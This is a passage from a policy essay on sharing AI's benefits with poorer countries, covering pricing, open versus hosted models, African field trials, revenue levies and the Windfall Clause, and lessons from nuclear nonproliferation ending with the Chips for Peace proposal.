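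Companies can charge less in poorer countries, as Netflix and Microsoft do. OpenAI began doing so in August 2025 with a plan for India that costs 399 rupees a month, less than $5. A lower price can pay for itself by bringing in money from people who would otherwise pay nothing. But people in rich countries can use a VPN to claim the lower price, which limits this approach.

Governments can also subsidise access, as donors do with vaccines through the international alliance Gavi. They can promise to buy a tool that doesn't yet exist, such as a reliable diagnostic assistant in Hausa, so that companies have a reason to make it. Narrow tools like this are useful in health and farming and carry less risk of misuse than a general model.

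Dennis and colleagues take seriously the objection that much of this is unnecessary because markets spread AI anyway. Prices are falling, and free versions of the main chatbots work in most countries. The objection is fairly strong for office workers in Lagos or Lima, but weaker for people no company expects to profit from, including the 63% of sub-Saharan Africans who were not online in 2023.

Even a free service can widen gaps within a country. Seuyong and colleagues (2023), cited by Dennis and colleagues, found that 47% of city residents in sub-Saharan Africa had internet access, compared with 12% of rural residents. If a government there offered every pupil a free AI tutor, city children would be about four times as likely as rural children to be able to use it.

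### Hosted access or published weights

A company that wants to share a model can offer hosted access or publish the model's weights (its parameters). Hosting lets the company watch for dangerous requests, improve its safeguards after release and block a user who is designing a weapon. Users of a hosted model need only a phone or laptop and an internet connection.

A hospital that relies on hosted access has to send its patients' records abroad. It can lose service if the undersea cable breaks, the company raises its price or a foreign government orders a cut-off. If the model's weights are published, the hospital can run it in its own building, and local engineers can adapt it to the language patients speak. The Indian government's AI programme plans to build Indian applications on open models for this reason. Demand for open models is large. By the end of 2024, people in more than 150 countries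 had downloaded Meta's open models hundreds of millions of times.

But anyone can strip the safeguards from published weights, so the case for publishing depends on how much danger a release adds. Suppose publishing a model would bring poorer countries $2 billion a year in benefits that hosted access would not. If it also raised the yearly chance of a $5 trillion catastrophe by one in a thousand, the expected harm would be $5 billion a year, and the company should keep the model hosted. If others had already published similar weights, the added chance might be one in 100,000. The expected harm would then be $50 million a year, and publishing would be worthwhile.

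Nobody knows such probabilities to within a factor of ten. This uncertainty favours waiting to publish, since defenders can use the time to repair flaws and stock vaccines. However, open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, so if one company holds a model back, the delay may last only until someone else publishes a similar one.

A giver could mix the two by publishing last year's general model and a narrow one that reads chest X-rays, while offering its newest model only through its own computers. A health ministry could then fall back on the published models if the hosted service stopped. This seems the best arrangement for now, although it leaves the receiver about a year behind in the abilities that matter most for power.

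### What trials in Africa have found

Wiaterek and Snoeij object that few countries are ready to adopt the most advanced systems, so the benefits will go mainly to those already well placed. Field trials give some idea of how ready people need to be. Martín De Simone and colleagues at the World Bank tested a chatbot in Nigerian schools, and Owen Henkel and colleagues tested a maths tutor in Ghana. Robert Korom and colleagues, some of them at OpenAI, studied a tool that warns clinicians in Nairobi of possible mistakes. Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave Kenyan business owners an AI adviser.

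| Trial | Design | Effect | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria, English | Pupils chosen at random attended after-school sessions with a chatbot and a teacher for six weeks | Test scores rose by 0.31 standard deviations | The other pupils had no extra lessons |
| Ghana, maths | About 1,000 pupils in 11 schools; half used a tutor on a phone for an hour a week over eight months | Maths scores rose by a little over a third of a standard deviation | The tutor also meant more time on maths |
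| Kenya, clinics | 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics, with or without the tool | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors | No clear difference in how patients recovered |
| Kenya, small businesses | 640 owners, half of them with an adviser on WhatsApp | No effect on average | Results differed sharply between owners |

An effect of 0.31 standard deviations moves an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd. That is a large gain for a six-week programme, but a human teacher with the same extra hours might have achieved much of it. To find out what the AI adds, a trial would have to give the comparison group ordinary after-school lessons.

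The clinics had kept their records on computers for years before the trial, and managers coached staff to act on the warnings. A clinic with paper records could not have used the tool. In the business trial, owners who were already doing well gained about 15%, while struggling owners did about 8% worse, apparently because they asked for help with harder problems.

The objection about readiness is partly right, because an unassisted chatbot can widen the gap between strong and weak users. But the requirements are modest where a teacher or manager guides users, and the Ghanaian tutor ran on an ordinary phone. A donor can start in schools and clinics that already have electricity and staff, and pay for electricity and internet elsewhere. Dennis and colleagues recommend such infrastructure as an immediate step because it helps however AI develops and adds little danger.

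### Working out the money

Money is the most flexible gift because the recipient can spend it on AI, power lines or malaria nets. *Democratising AI* (2023) also argues that sharing is fair, because AI companies draw on centuries of human effort recorded in their training data.

One percent of the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic is a useful first estimate. Companies often report a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) put OpenAI's run rate at nearly $70 billion in September, and *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) relays a figure of $65 billion for Anthropic at the end of July. The two figures total about $135 billion.

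Newer figures for OpenAI and Anthropic differ from the earlier ones, but the total is nearly the same. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* puts OpenAI near $50 billion. Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), a hostile commentary that draws on The Wall Street Journal, attributes the difference from the earlier OpenAI figure to partners' revenue included in that figure. Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (2026) takes Anthropic's $81 billion from a company filing in November. The new total of about $131 billion is approximate because Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners as its own revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some of them (*OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал*, 2026).

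One percent is therefore about $1.3 billion a year. The low-income countries have roughly 650 million people, so each person would get $2, enough for three days of a $20 monthly subscription. If the money went instead to ten million teachers and nurses, each would have $130 a year to spend on AI services, which could help them considerably in their work.

The sum could grow quickly. You and Bye calculate that the two companies' combined run rate rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. If it tripled every year from now, 1% would come to about $18 a person after two years. But OpenAI's run rate was no higher at the end of November than at the end of September, according to Freedom Bunker, so planning on tripling would be unwise.

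Neither company could yet pay a levy out of profit. Business Today's *OpenAI’s revenue hits $10 billion, but its losses are still staggering* reports that in the third quarter OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion and Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million. At present, their investors would be paying any levy on revenue, and a levy on profit would raise nothing.

### The Windfall Clause

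O’Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, designed a levy for a much richer future. A company would sign a binding contract now to give away part of its profits if they ever reached a substantial share of world output. The payment works like income tax, with higher rates on higher slices of profit. In their illustration, a company pays:

- nothing on profit up to 0.1% of world output
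- 1% on the slice from 0.1% to 1%
- 20% on the slice from 1% to 10%
- 50% on anything above 10%

A company whose profit before tax equals 2% of world output would owe

(0.1% × 0) + (0.9% × 0.01) + (1% × 0.20) = 0.209% of world output,

or about 10.5% of its profit. With world output at about $120 trillion, the payments would be:

| Profit as a share of world output | Profit | Payment | Payment as a share of profit |
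|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $120 billion | Nothing | 0% |
| 1% | $1.2 trillion | $11 billion | 0.9% |
| 2% | $2.4 trillion | $251 billion | 10.5% |
| 10% | $12 trillion | $2.2 trillion | 18.1% |

In the third row, the payment is about $385 for each person in the low-income countries, far more than the $2 from a revenue levy today. But no company has ever earned as much as that row assumes. When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, only the oil company Saudi Aramco made enough to owe anything, and Apple's profit was about 0.06% of world output.

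The brackets also apply to each company separately. If five companies each made profits equal to 0.9% of world output, they would pay $48 billion in total. One company that made the same combined profit, 4.5%, would pay about $850 billion. Competition between AI companies would therefore shrink the fund even if their combined profits stayed the same. Basing the brackets on the whole industry's profits would solve this, but each company would then owe more when its competitors did well.

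### Who would have to be bound

To pay out, the contract must bind whichever company ends up with the profits, which may not be a model developer. If OpenAI and Anthropic sign but most of the gains go to chip makers, cloud companies or banks that use AI well, poor countries get nothing. The contract must also cover any company that later buys a signatory, and the signatory's own subsidiaries, since it could otherwise move its profits to them.

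Someone outside the company must be able to enforce the promise. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns and assigned anything above the cap to its nonprofit parent, but it dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025. Under the Windfall Clause, a company would owe the promised money to a separate distributor, which could sue for it.

Directors might fear that shareholders would sue them for signing. O'Keefe and colleagues think that the clause would survive a legal challenge in Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, because courts there should judge it by its expected cost on the day of signing. A 1% chance of paying $250 billion in 20 years has an expected cost of $2.5 billion, or about $650 million today at a discount rate of 7%. If a windfall had a 50% chance of arriving within three years, the expected cost today would be about $100 billion. Companies should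 therefore sign while a windfall still seems remote, although the promise also seems least urgent then.

A government that wanted the windfall for its own citizens could tax it first or forbid the transfer. One that wanted to share could do so without the contract, by taxing AI profits and raising its foreign aid. A tax would bind every company in the country, including those that would never sign. But voters usually prefer to spend at home. In 2023, only five of 31 rich donor countries met the UN's target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid.

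Dennis and colleagues describe another method that doesn't require companies' consent. A public fund could buy shares in AI companies and pay the dividends to poorer countries, so payments would rise with the profits of the companies disrupting their economies. But the fund would have to pay market prices, and 1% of OpenAI alone would cost about $12.5 billion at recent valuations.

### Trading benefits for cooperation

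A leading state may share more, and for longer, if it gets something in return. The United States could offer a country monitored access to the best American models, a share of the proceeds or help defending its networks. In exchange, the country might adopt safety standards, enforce export controls or give up its own risky frontier project. Cullen O'Keefe has proposed an alliance of this kind, modelled on the American offer of peaceful nuclear technology in the 1950s.

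Such a bargain depends on whether the other state believes the promise. Suppose it expects a net gain of $5 billion from its own project, and the United States offers it $8 billion in benefits to stop. If the state sees only an even chance of receiving them, it values the offer at $4 billion and refuses. It accepts only if it puts the chance above 62.5%. If the United States pays $3 billion in advance and promises the other $5 billion, a chance of just over 40% is enough. Paying in stages, as the other state carries out its part, would protect both sides.

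The bargain can also backfire. A state might start a project to be rewarded for stopping it. Dennis and colleagues cite a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) in which sharing technology narrows the gap between leader and follower, giving the follower enough chance of winning that it joins a race it would otherwise have stayed out of. Sharing the gains instead makes coming second less bad without making the follower more likely to win, so it is the safer offer to a possible competitor.

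Critics can fairly say that sharing AI's benefits does not ease rivals' fears. Giving every child in Malawi a tutor would not reassure the Chinese government, and might even worry it more. Wiaterek and Snoeij compare benefit sharing to foreign aid as an instrument of soft power, and say that poorer countries feel growing pressure to choose between American and Chinese suppliers.

To reassure China, the United States would have to share power in a way it could not reverse. Shares in American AI companies would not be enough, because they could be frozen, as Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves in 2022. Chips would be harder to take back, but Washington least wants to give those. Smaller exchanges are possible where they make both sides safer. The United States already shares satellite tracking data with China to prevent collisions in orbit, and AI that spots new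 epidemics early could be shared for a similar reason. Such exchanges would help a little, but they would not remove the fear of falling behind.

### Programmes that exist

Most existing programmes are either sales or small gifts. President Trump created the American AI Exports programme by executive order in July 2025. One of its stated purposes is to reduce the world's dependence on AI from America's adversaries. The Commerce Department invites groups of companies to propose complete packages of chips, data centres, models and applications to sell abroad. The government can support the packages it selects with loans and guarantees. Buyers get working systems quickly, but those who buy a whole package will find it hard to change suppliers.

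American export finance for AI had been tiny until then. The Export-Import Bank authorised nearly $8 million for purchases of American AI between January 2020 and September 2023. Gifts have been small too. Washington pledged $100 million in 2024 to expand access and skills in developing countries, and Britain, Canada, the United States and the Gates Foundation, with African partners, committed a similar sum to Africa in 2023. Each of these commitments comes to about 15 cents per person in low-income countries. China offers training places and founded WAICO partly to spread access.

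UN Secretary-General António Guterres has proposed a global fund for AI skills, data and computing in developing countries, with a target of up to $3 billion. One percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue would meet that target in a little over two years, but contributions are voluntary.

Public compute schemes have more money, but they mostly serve the countries that pay for them. The United States, Britain and the European Union provide computing for their own researchers. India is the main poorer country with such a scheme. It has budgeted more than $1 billion for its AI programme since 2024 and rents out tens of thousands of chips at subsidised prices. A country with a tenth of India's budget could not do this alone, but several neighbours might do it together.

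About 90 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. They agreed on a voluntary charter for spreading access to AI resources and on a shared collection of applications that other countries could copy. The declaration does not require anyone to provide chips or money. Its value will depend on whether public bodies, such as health ministries, use the applications.

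### How failure would show

A donor should publish how much it has paid alongside how much it pledged, and how much of its computing credit the recipients have used. These figures would give the earliest warning of problems. If half the credits expire unused, the recipients probably lacked engineers or electricity, and the next grant should pay for those.

Exam results and recovery rates are a better test of growth than user numbers, because a pupil can open a chatbot every day and learn nothing. Evaluators should compare how much these measures improve in places that got the service first and in similar places still waiting for it. They should report results separately for villages and for the weakest pupils, since an average could hide losses like those of the struggling Kenyan businesses.

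To measure self-determination, a government can check how many of its services would still work after a month without the foreign supplier, and how many of the researchers it trained are still in the country after five years. If both numbers fall while use of the shared AI rises, sharing has made the country more dependent, and more free access would make that worse.

A bargain meant to calm competition fails if the other state takes the benefits and secretly continues its project, or if it stops and does not receive the promised benefits. Either could happen within a year or two. If the Windfall Clause failed, it could take much longer for anyone to notice, because companies that never sign it have made no promise to break.

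## Sharing peaceful uses without spreading weapons: the nuclear record

Governments have tried once before to share the benefits of a dangerous technology while limiting the spread of its weapons. Since the 1950s, the nuclear powers have trained other countries' scientists and sold them reactors and fuel. In return, most of those countries have promised not to build bombs and have let inspectors in. Far fewer states have nuclear weapons than people once feared. It is harder to tell whether the sharing lowered that number or raised it.

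### How governments built the bargain

The United States first tried secrecy, and in 1946 Congress stopped nearly all nuclear cooperation with other countries. That same year, the Soviet Union opposed the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control. Secrecy did not last, because the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 and Britain tested one in 1952.

On 8 December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a different approach in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations. He described what nuclear energy could do for medicine, farming and electricity, and called for an international agency to spread these uses, according to the University of Vienna's *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace Speech, 1953*. The nuclear powers would give the agency weapons-grade uranium and other materials to share with other nations, according to the US Department of Energy's *Nuclear Age Timeline*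 (1993). These contributions would also have left less material for bombs.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957, but it never became the bank Eisenhower described. The United States preferred to deal with countries directly and soon had agreements with dozens of them. The agency turned mainly to technical help and inspection.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, those that had tested a device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. About 190 states have joined. India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The treaty text, in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, contains five main promises:

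| Article | Who promises | What they promise | Amount or deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| II | States without nuclear weapons | Not to make or acquire them | Total, from the day of joining |
| III | States without nuclear weapons | To accept inspection of all their peaceful nuclear material | Within about two years |
| III | All members | To export nuclear material and special equipment only under inspection | Immediate |
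| IV | All members, above all the advanced ones | To respect every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy and help with equipment, materials and knowledge | None |
| VI | All members, in practice the five | To negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament | None |

An article in the IAEA Bulletin (2005) describes the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty as a system of rewards for giving up weapons. But the duty is more precise than the reward. Inspectors could check a government's promise to give up the bomb in kilograms of nuclear material, while the government could not know how many reactors it would get in return. The inspections also cover only states without nuclear weapons, as vLex's *Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* points out.

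Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty is a promise to share the benefits of peaceful nuclear technology. The disarmament commitment in Article VI comes closest to sharing power, because fulfilling it would end the special position of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states. They and the other nuclear-armed states have cut the world's stock of warheads from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, but none of the five has given up its arsenal.

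### How inspectors account for nuclear material

Nuclear safeguards work much like a bank audit. A government starts by declaring all its nuclear material to the IAEA and describing the design of each plant that holds any. The operator of each plant then measures what comes in, what goes out and what is left at each stocktaking. The books and the stock rarely match exactly, and the difference is the material unaccounted for:

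opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg, ships 40 kg and finds 107 kg at the end. Three kilograms are unaccounted for. They may be stuck in the pipes, a measurement may have been wrong, or someone may have taken them.

The agency's inspectors visit the plant to check its records against the material there. They count and weigh items and send samples to a laboratory. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved anything.

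The agency judges how much missing material should cause alarm by using a "significant quantity", roughly the amount a state would need to make a first bomb, allowing for losses in production. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 (the rare form that sustains a chain reaction) in highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and some critics argue that a skilled designer would need much less. The agency aims to detect the loss of pure plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month, because turning it into a weapon might take only weeks.

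Accounting works well at an ordinary power station, where the fuel comes in numbered assemblies that inspectors can count. It works less well at a reprocessing plant, which dissolves used fuel to extract plutonium. If a large plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors also monitor the plant continuously to make up for this, but an owner that expelled them could still build a bomb quickly.

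Undeclared sites are a bigger problem. Iraq had joined the treaty and accepted inspection of its declared sites while it worked on enrichment in secret. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, judges that Iraq was probably only a few years from a crude bomb when the 1991 Gulf War led to the end of its programme. In 1997, the agency introduced the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that lets inspectors visit more places and look for traces of hidden work.

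In *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, Roberts is not convinced that better tools are enough. Of the violations he reviews, the IAEA detected only North Korea's. Inspectors can report a diversion, but they rely on other states to stop it from leading to a bomb. Roberts doubts those states would react fast enough, since they don't agree on what to do about a suspected violator.

### India's test and the suppliers' rules

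In May 1974, India exploded a nuclear device that it called peaceful. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied in the 1950s and that used heavy water from the United States. India had promised both countries to use their help only for peaceful purposes, but neither had insisted on inspections. At full output the reactor made about 9 kg of plutonium a year, slightly more than one significant quantity. India had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the test did not violate it.

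The main exporting countries, which became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, began meeting in 1975 and in 1978 published common rules that called for safeguards on what they sold. The United States also worked to block the most dangerous sales. In the 1970s, Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan all tried to buy enrichment or reprocessing technology, and each said it was for nuclear energy. Miller finds that the United States wholly or partly succeeded in every case, either stopping the export or adding safeguards.

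A country could still accept inspectors at a reactor it had bought and keep them out of one it had built itself. From 1978, the United States sold nuclear goods only to countries that accepted inspection at all their nuclear sites. The rest of the group adopted that rule in 1992, 18 years after India's test.

In 2008, at American urging, the group made an exception for India, allowing it to buy reactors and fuel while keeping its weapons. Supporters pointed out that more Indian reactors would come under inspection. Critics answered that India was getting the treaty's benefits without joining it. Fuhrmann's *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* examined more than 2,000 agreements on civil nuclear cooperation and found that strategic interests explained them much better than concern about the spread of weapons did. The reward promised in Article IV therefore depended more on a country's strategic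 value to suppliers than on its record on nonproliferation.

### Whether civil help spread weapons

Scholars disagree about how civil nuclear help affects the spread of weapons, partly because they count different things as help. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) included agreements of every kind. *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009) counted only "sensitive" assistance: help with designing or building a bomb, a large amount of weapons-grade material, or help with building a plant that could make it. *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow, 2014) examined the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, and Miller looked at power reactors.

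| Study | Data | Method | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuhrmann | More than 2,000 agreements, 1950–2000 | Statistical analysis, with case studies of India and Pakistan | Countries that received help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed |
| Kroenig | 156 countries, 1945–2000 | Year-by-year risk of acquiring the bomb | 8.1 times the risk after sensitive assistance |
| Brown and Kaplow | IAEA technical cooperation | Statistical analysis | Help with making or processing nuclear fuel went with the pursuit of weapons |
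| Miller | Power reactors and weapons programmes, 1954–2000 | Yearly odds of starting a weapons programme | 1.4 times the odds after allowing for wealth and industry, not distinguishable from no effect |

Fuhrmann finds that even seemingly harmless nuclear help, such as training scientists, makes weapons more likely, especially in countries under threat. In a post for the Council on Foreign Relations, he adds that the danger is greatest when a crisis follows the aid. This is plausible because a frightened government with trained physicists and a reactor can build a bomb sooner than one with neither.

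But agreements are only a rough measure of how much help a country received. Miller notes that more than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power and never started building a power reactor. Causation could also run the other way, since a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to seek agreements. *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010) contains replies from four scholars to Fuhrmann's article.

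Kroenig finds a larger effect and offers a clearer explanation for it. Before 1958, Israel had little more than a small research reactor. France then built it a large reactor and a reprocessing plant, gave it a bomb design and trained its scientists, and by 1967 Israel had a weapon. The Soviet Union sent China parts for its enrichment and reprocessing plants. China later gave Pakistan weapons-grade uranium and a bomb design, and Pakistan's A. Q. Khan passed technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

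The size of the effect is uncertain. Kroenig's standard error implies a 95% interval from about 2 to 28 times the risk. The interval is wide because only nine states acquired the bomb in those years, and just three had received sensitive help. Among the 18 states that already had weapons programmes, help multiplied the risk by 4.4. Nine of the 12 recipients had no bomb by 2000, and only one of those nine, North Korea, has built one since. Kroenig's classification is also open to question, since he lists Egypt as a recipient in 1980 but elsewhere says suppliers turned it away. A country's own industry mattered even more than help, as countries with a steel industry and plenty of electricity had about 31 times the risk of the rest.

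Miller's study is the most reassuring. In an average year, 0.17% of countries with a working power reactor started a weapons programme, compared with 0.25% of those without one. If countries with reactors under construction are included in the first group, its rate becomes the higher of the two, at 0.51% against 0.20%. These percentages are based on only about 15 programme starts, four of them in countries that had or were building reactors, so a single case can change the comparison. Among countries that did seek the bomb, having a nuclear energy programme made little difference to success. Four of the nine with an energy programme succeeded, as did three of the eight without one.

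Miller thinks the politics of a nuclear power programme cancel out the technical advantage it gives a country seeking weapons. A power programme brings in foreign engineers, inspectors and spies, which makes secret weapons work harder to hide. It also gives a country more to lose from sanctions. When he wrote, 31 countries ran nuclear power plants, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type. Israel, North Korea and Syria had all pursued weapons in secret without a power programme.

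Hymans (2011) argues that civil nuclear cooperation may often hold back a developing country's ability to build weapons. For example, foreign contacts can give its best scientists opportunities to work elsewhere, as also happens with AI training programmes.

However, Miller's measure leaves out research reactors, one of which produced India's plutonium. His result therefore supports selling power reactors much more than it supports giving away research equipment. Together, the studies suggest that helping countries generate power has added little to the danger, while giving them the means to make plutonium or enriched uranium has added a good deal. Training and research reactors fall somewhere in between. Brown and Kaplow's finding fits this, since the help that worried them concerned nuclear fuel.

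A supplier can act on this difference by selling fuel but keeping the fuel plants at home. The Soviet Union did this with several of its allies and took back the used fuel, with the plutonium it contained. The allies got their electricity, although Moscow could have cut it off by withholding fuel.

Refusing projects can also cause disputes between countries. Cuba, Indonesia, Syria and others complained that the IAEA's board was using technical help as a political tool when it cancelled or suspended some aid projects in Iran, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Technical Cooperation*. Western diplomats replied that the board could not support work that might lead to a bomb.

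### Why so few states have the bomb

In March 1963, when four states had nuclear weapons, President John F. Kennedy said he feared there might be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. By 1975 there were about seven, counting Israel, which has never admitted to having any. Today there are nine: the Non-Proliferation Treaty's five nuclear-weapon states, India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan. South Africa built six bombs but later dismantled them.

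The difference between 20 and seven does not measure what the treaty achieved. Kennedy wanted a ban on nuclear tests, and he was describing what might happen if diplomacy failed. In addition, many governments never wanted a bomb. Miller counts 28 countries that had nuclear energy programmes between 1945 and 2009 and never pursued weapons, though a few, such as Sweden and Switzerland, seriously considered them.

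Alliances are probably a large part of the explanation. In Kroenig's main model, a defence pact with a nuclear-armed state cut the risk of acquiring the bomb by about 83%. The evidence for that figure is weak, and weaker still among states that already had weapons programmes, but history supports the broader point about alliances. West Germany and Japan could have built bombs but relied on American ones instead. In the 1970s, the United States used South Korea's and Taiwan's dependence on it to make them stop their weapons work.

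The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman gave a less flattering account of the treaty in 2015, describing it as collusion between the two superpowers. Each wanted to stop the other's friends from getting the bomb, and in return agreed to restrain its own. Help with civil nuclear technology made the deal easier for other countries to accept, while pressure from both superpowers made it harder to refuse. Their account explains why Washington and Moscow could present matching drafts of the treaty in 1967, when they were on opposite sides of the Vietnam War. It also explains some exceptions, such as Pakistan, whose bomb program the United States did little to stop in the 1980s because it needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan.

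Statistics cannot separate the effects of American protection, foreign reactors and inspections, because there are few cases and the same countries often had all three. But superpower pressure seems to have been the main restraint in the hardest cases, such as South Korea. Safeguards helped governments see when to apply that pressure. The promise of reactors was probably the weakest part of the bargain, because suppliers did little to make their help conditional on good behaviour.

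If that is right, the bargain is in more danger than its inspection record suggests. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, credits treaties and American security commitments with much of the past success, but sees new reasons to doubt it will last. CNAS (2026) examines South Korea, Saudi Arabia and Turkey as possible future nuclear powers. Harvard's Belfer Center also warns that several global trends are reviving the prospect of more nuclear-armed states. An ally that stops trusting American protection may want its own bomb, even if inspections work well.

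### A promise without inspection

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975, bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons. Like the nuclear treaty, it promises members the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes. But it does not provide for inspections. A member that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused country may have a veto.

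The Soviet Union, one of the convention's three official sponsors, secretly expanded its weapons programme after signing. Part of the work took place in Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and the outside world could not prove otherwise until the government changed. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's role in 1992.

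Most members of the Biological Weapons Convention have probably complied, but nobody can be sure. Talks on an inspection system collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspectors would miss real weapons work and expose companies' trade secrets. The objection was partly self-serving, since American companies had the most secrets to protect, but the difficulty was real. A tank used to grow bacteria for vaccines can also grow anthrax, so an inspector has to learn a great deal about a laboratory to know what it is for.

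### How far AI resembles nuclear energy

In a 2023 article, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe developed this difficulty into a general theory of when states can limit a dual-use technology. It depends on how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, and on how deeply the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the economy. If the uses look alike, inspectors need more access, and if the technology is widely integrated, that access exposes more secrets. Agreements are least likely when both are true.

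Peaceful and military uses of nuclear energy are fairly easy to tell apart. Most power reactors run on uranium with 3% to 5% uranium-235, while weapons usually need about 90%, and inspectors can measure the difference. It also helps that few factories or army units handle either kind. But the step from reactor fuel to weapons material is smaller than it looks, because enriching uranium to 5% takes about 70% of the work needed to reach 90%.

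Nothing in a frontier AI model's parameters shows whether someone will use it for defence or attack, and armies, banks and schools may all run the same model. A narrow tool such as an X-ray reader is much easier to judge because it can do little else. For a general model, someone has to monitor how people use it, which is possible only with hosted access, where the model stays on the provider's servers. Hosted access resembles the Soviet fuel arrangement in that the customer gets the service but never owns the dangerous part.

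Nuclear accounting depends on theft leaving a shortfall. If someone steals 8 kg of plutonium, the stock is 8 kg short. Copying an AI model leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a connection of one gigabit a second could transfer in a little over two hours. Suppliers could stop selling reactors after India's nuclear test, but a developer cannot recall a model once its weights have been openly released.

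The closest AI equivalent of plutonium is the advanced chip, which very few factories can make and which inspectors could count. But the number of chips needed for a given AI ability falls every year, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends mainly on physics and has changed slowly. Suppose a dangerous ability needs 100,000 chips today and improved methods cut that requirement by two-thirds each year. After three years it would need about 3,700 chips, and inspectors still using the original threshold could overlook enough chips for almost 27 such projects. A "significant quantity" for AI would therefore need regular revision, and it would become less useful as it approached the number of chips an ordinary company owns.

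Governments built the first nuclear bombs and at first owned nearly all the material that could make more, whereas private companies own most frontier AI models and chips. This difference matters less for exports, because states have controlled private nuclear companies for decades. A few companies in five countries build most of the world's power reactors, and they need export licences. A similarly small number of companies make AI chips. The difference matters more for models, because a company can publish one in an afternoon, and in many countries it can do so without permission.

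Sixteen years passed between Eisenhower's speech and the treaty's entry into force. After India's test, the suppliers took nearly four years to publish common rules, which was fast for diplomacy. In those nearly four years, a quantity that doubles every four months would double 11 times and grow about 2,000-fold. AI's abilities may not keep up that pace, but negotiators would be unwise to assume that the technology they are discussing will still be the most dangerous one when they finish. One reason to start with supplier rules is that they can change faster than treaties.

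These differences make the nuclear approach far more useful for chips than for AI models. A government can sell chips on conditions, count them and refuse the next shipment if the buyer breaks the conditions. Nuclear precedents don't help much once it has released a model's parameters.

### Chips for Peace

The closest AI version of the nuclear bargain is "Chips for Peace", which the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe proposed in 2024. The United States and its allies would commit to regulating frontier AI at home to make it safe and to sharing its benefits widely, above all with states that would otherwise miss out. They would also commit to preventing countries outside the group from undermining either effort, and would do this mainly by controlling exports of chips and chipmaking machines.

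O'Keefe builds on the most successful part of the nuclear record, the control of a scarce input by a few suppliers. Advanced chips depend on American designs, Dutch and Japanese machines, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea, so a small group of friendly governments could act together. His plan is fairer than nuclear safeguards in one way, because the suppliers would accept safety rules for their own companies, while the treaty requires inspection only of states without the bomb.

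The main weakness of O'Keefe's proposal is that China is outside the group. If Coe and Vaynman are right, the nuclear treaty worked because both superpowers enforced it and a country that refused the terms had nowhere else to go, but a country that rejected O'Keefe's terms could turn to China. Something similar happened in the 1970s, when France and West Germany were willing to sell fuel technology that the United States wanted to withhold. For the next few years Huawei will make too few chips to replace Nvidia, so the conditions on hardware would still be effective. Conditions on models would have little effect, since anyone can already download good Chinese ones.

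The allies may not keep to the plan. Export controls cost companies sales, and the United States already allows some sales of powerful chips to China. The 2008 exception for India shows that a leading supplier can change the rules for a partner it wants. Each exception would give other countries reason to doubt the conditions placed on them.

O'Keefe's promise of benefits also needs numbers. Article IV of the nuclear treaty offered the "fullest possible exchange", and members have argued for more than 50 years about what that means. A firmer offer might give each country that accepts the safety rules the use of 10,000 advanced chips for ten years, hosted by a supplier it chooses. At a rental price of $2 an hour per chip, that would cost about $175 million a year for each country. For 100 countries, it would cost $17.5 billion a year and use about a million chips, or 6% of the world's present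 stock. The suppliers could afford that, and each country would know within a month whether it was getting the chips it was promised.

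## Keeping shared AI from becoming a means of pressure

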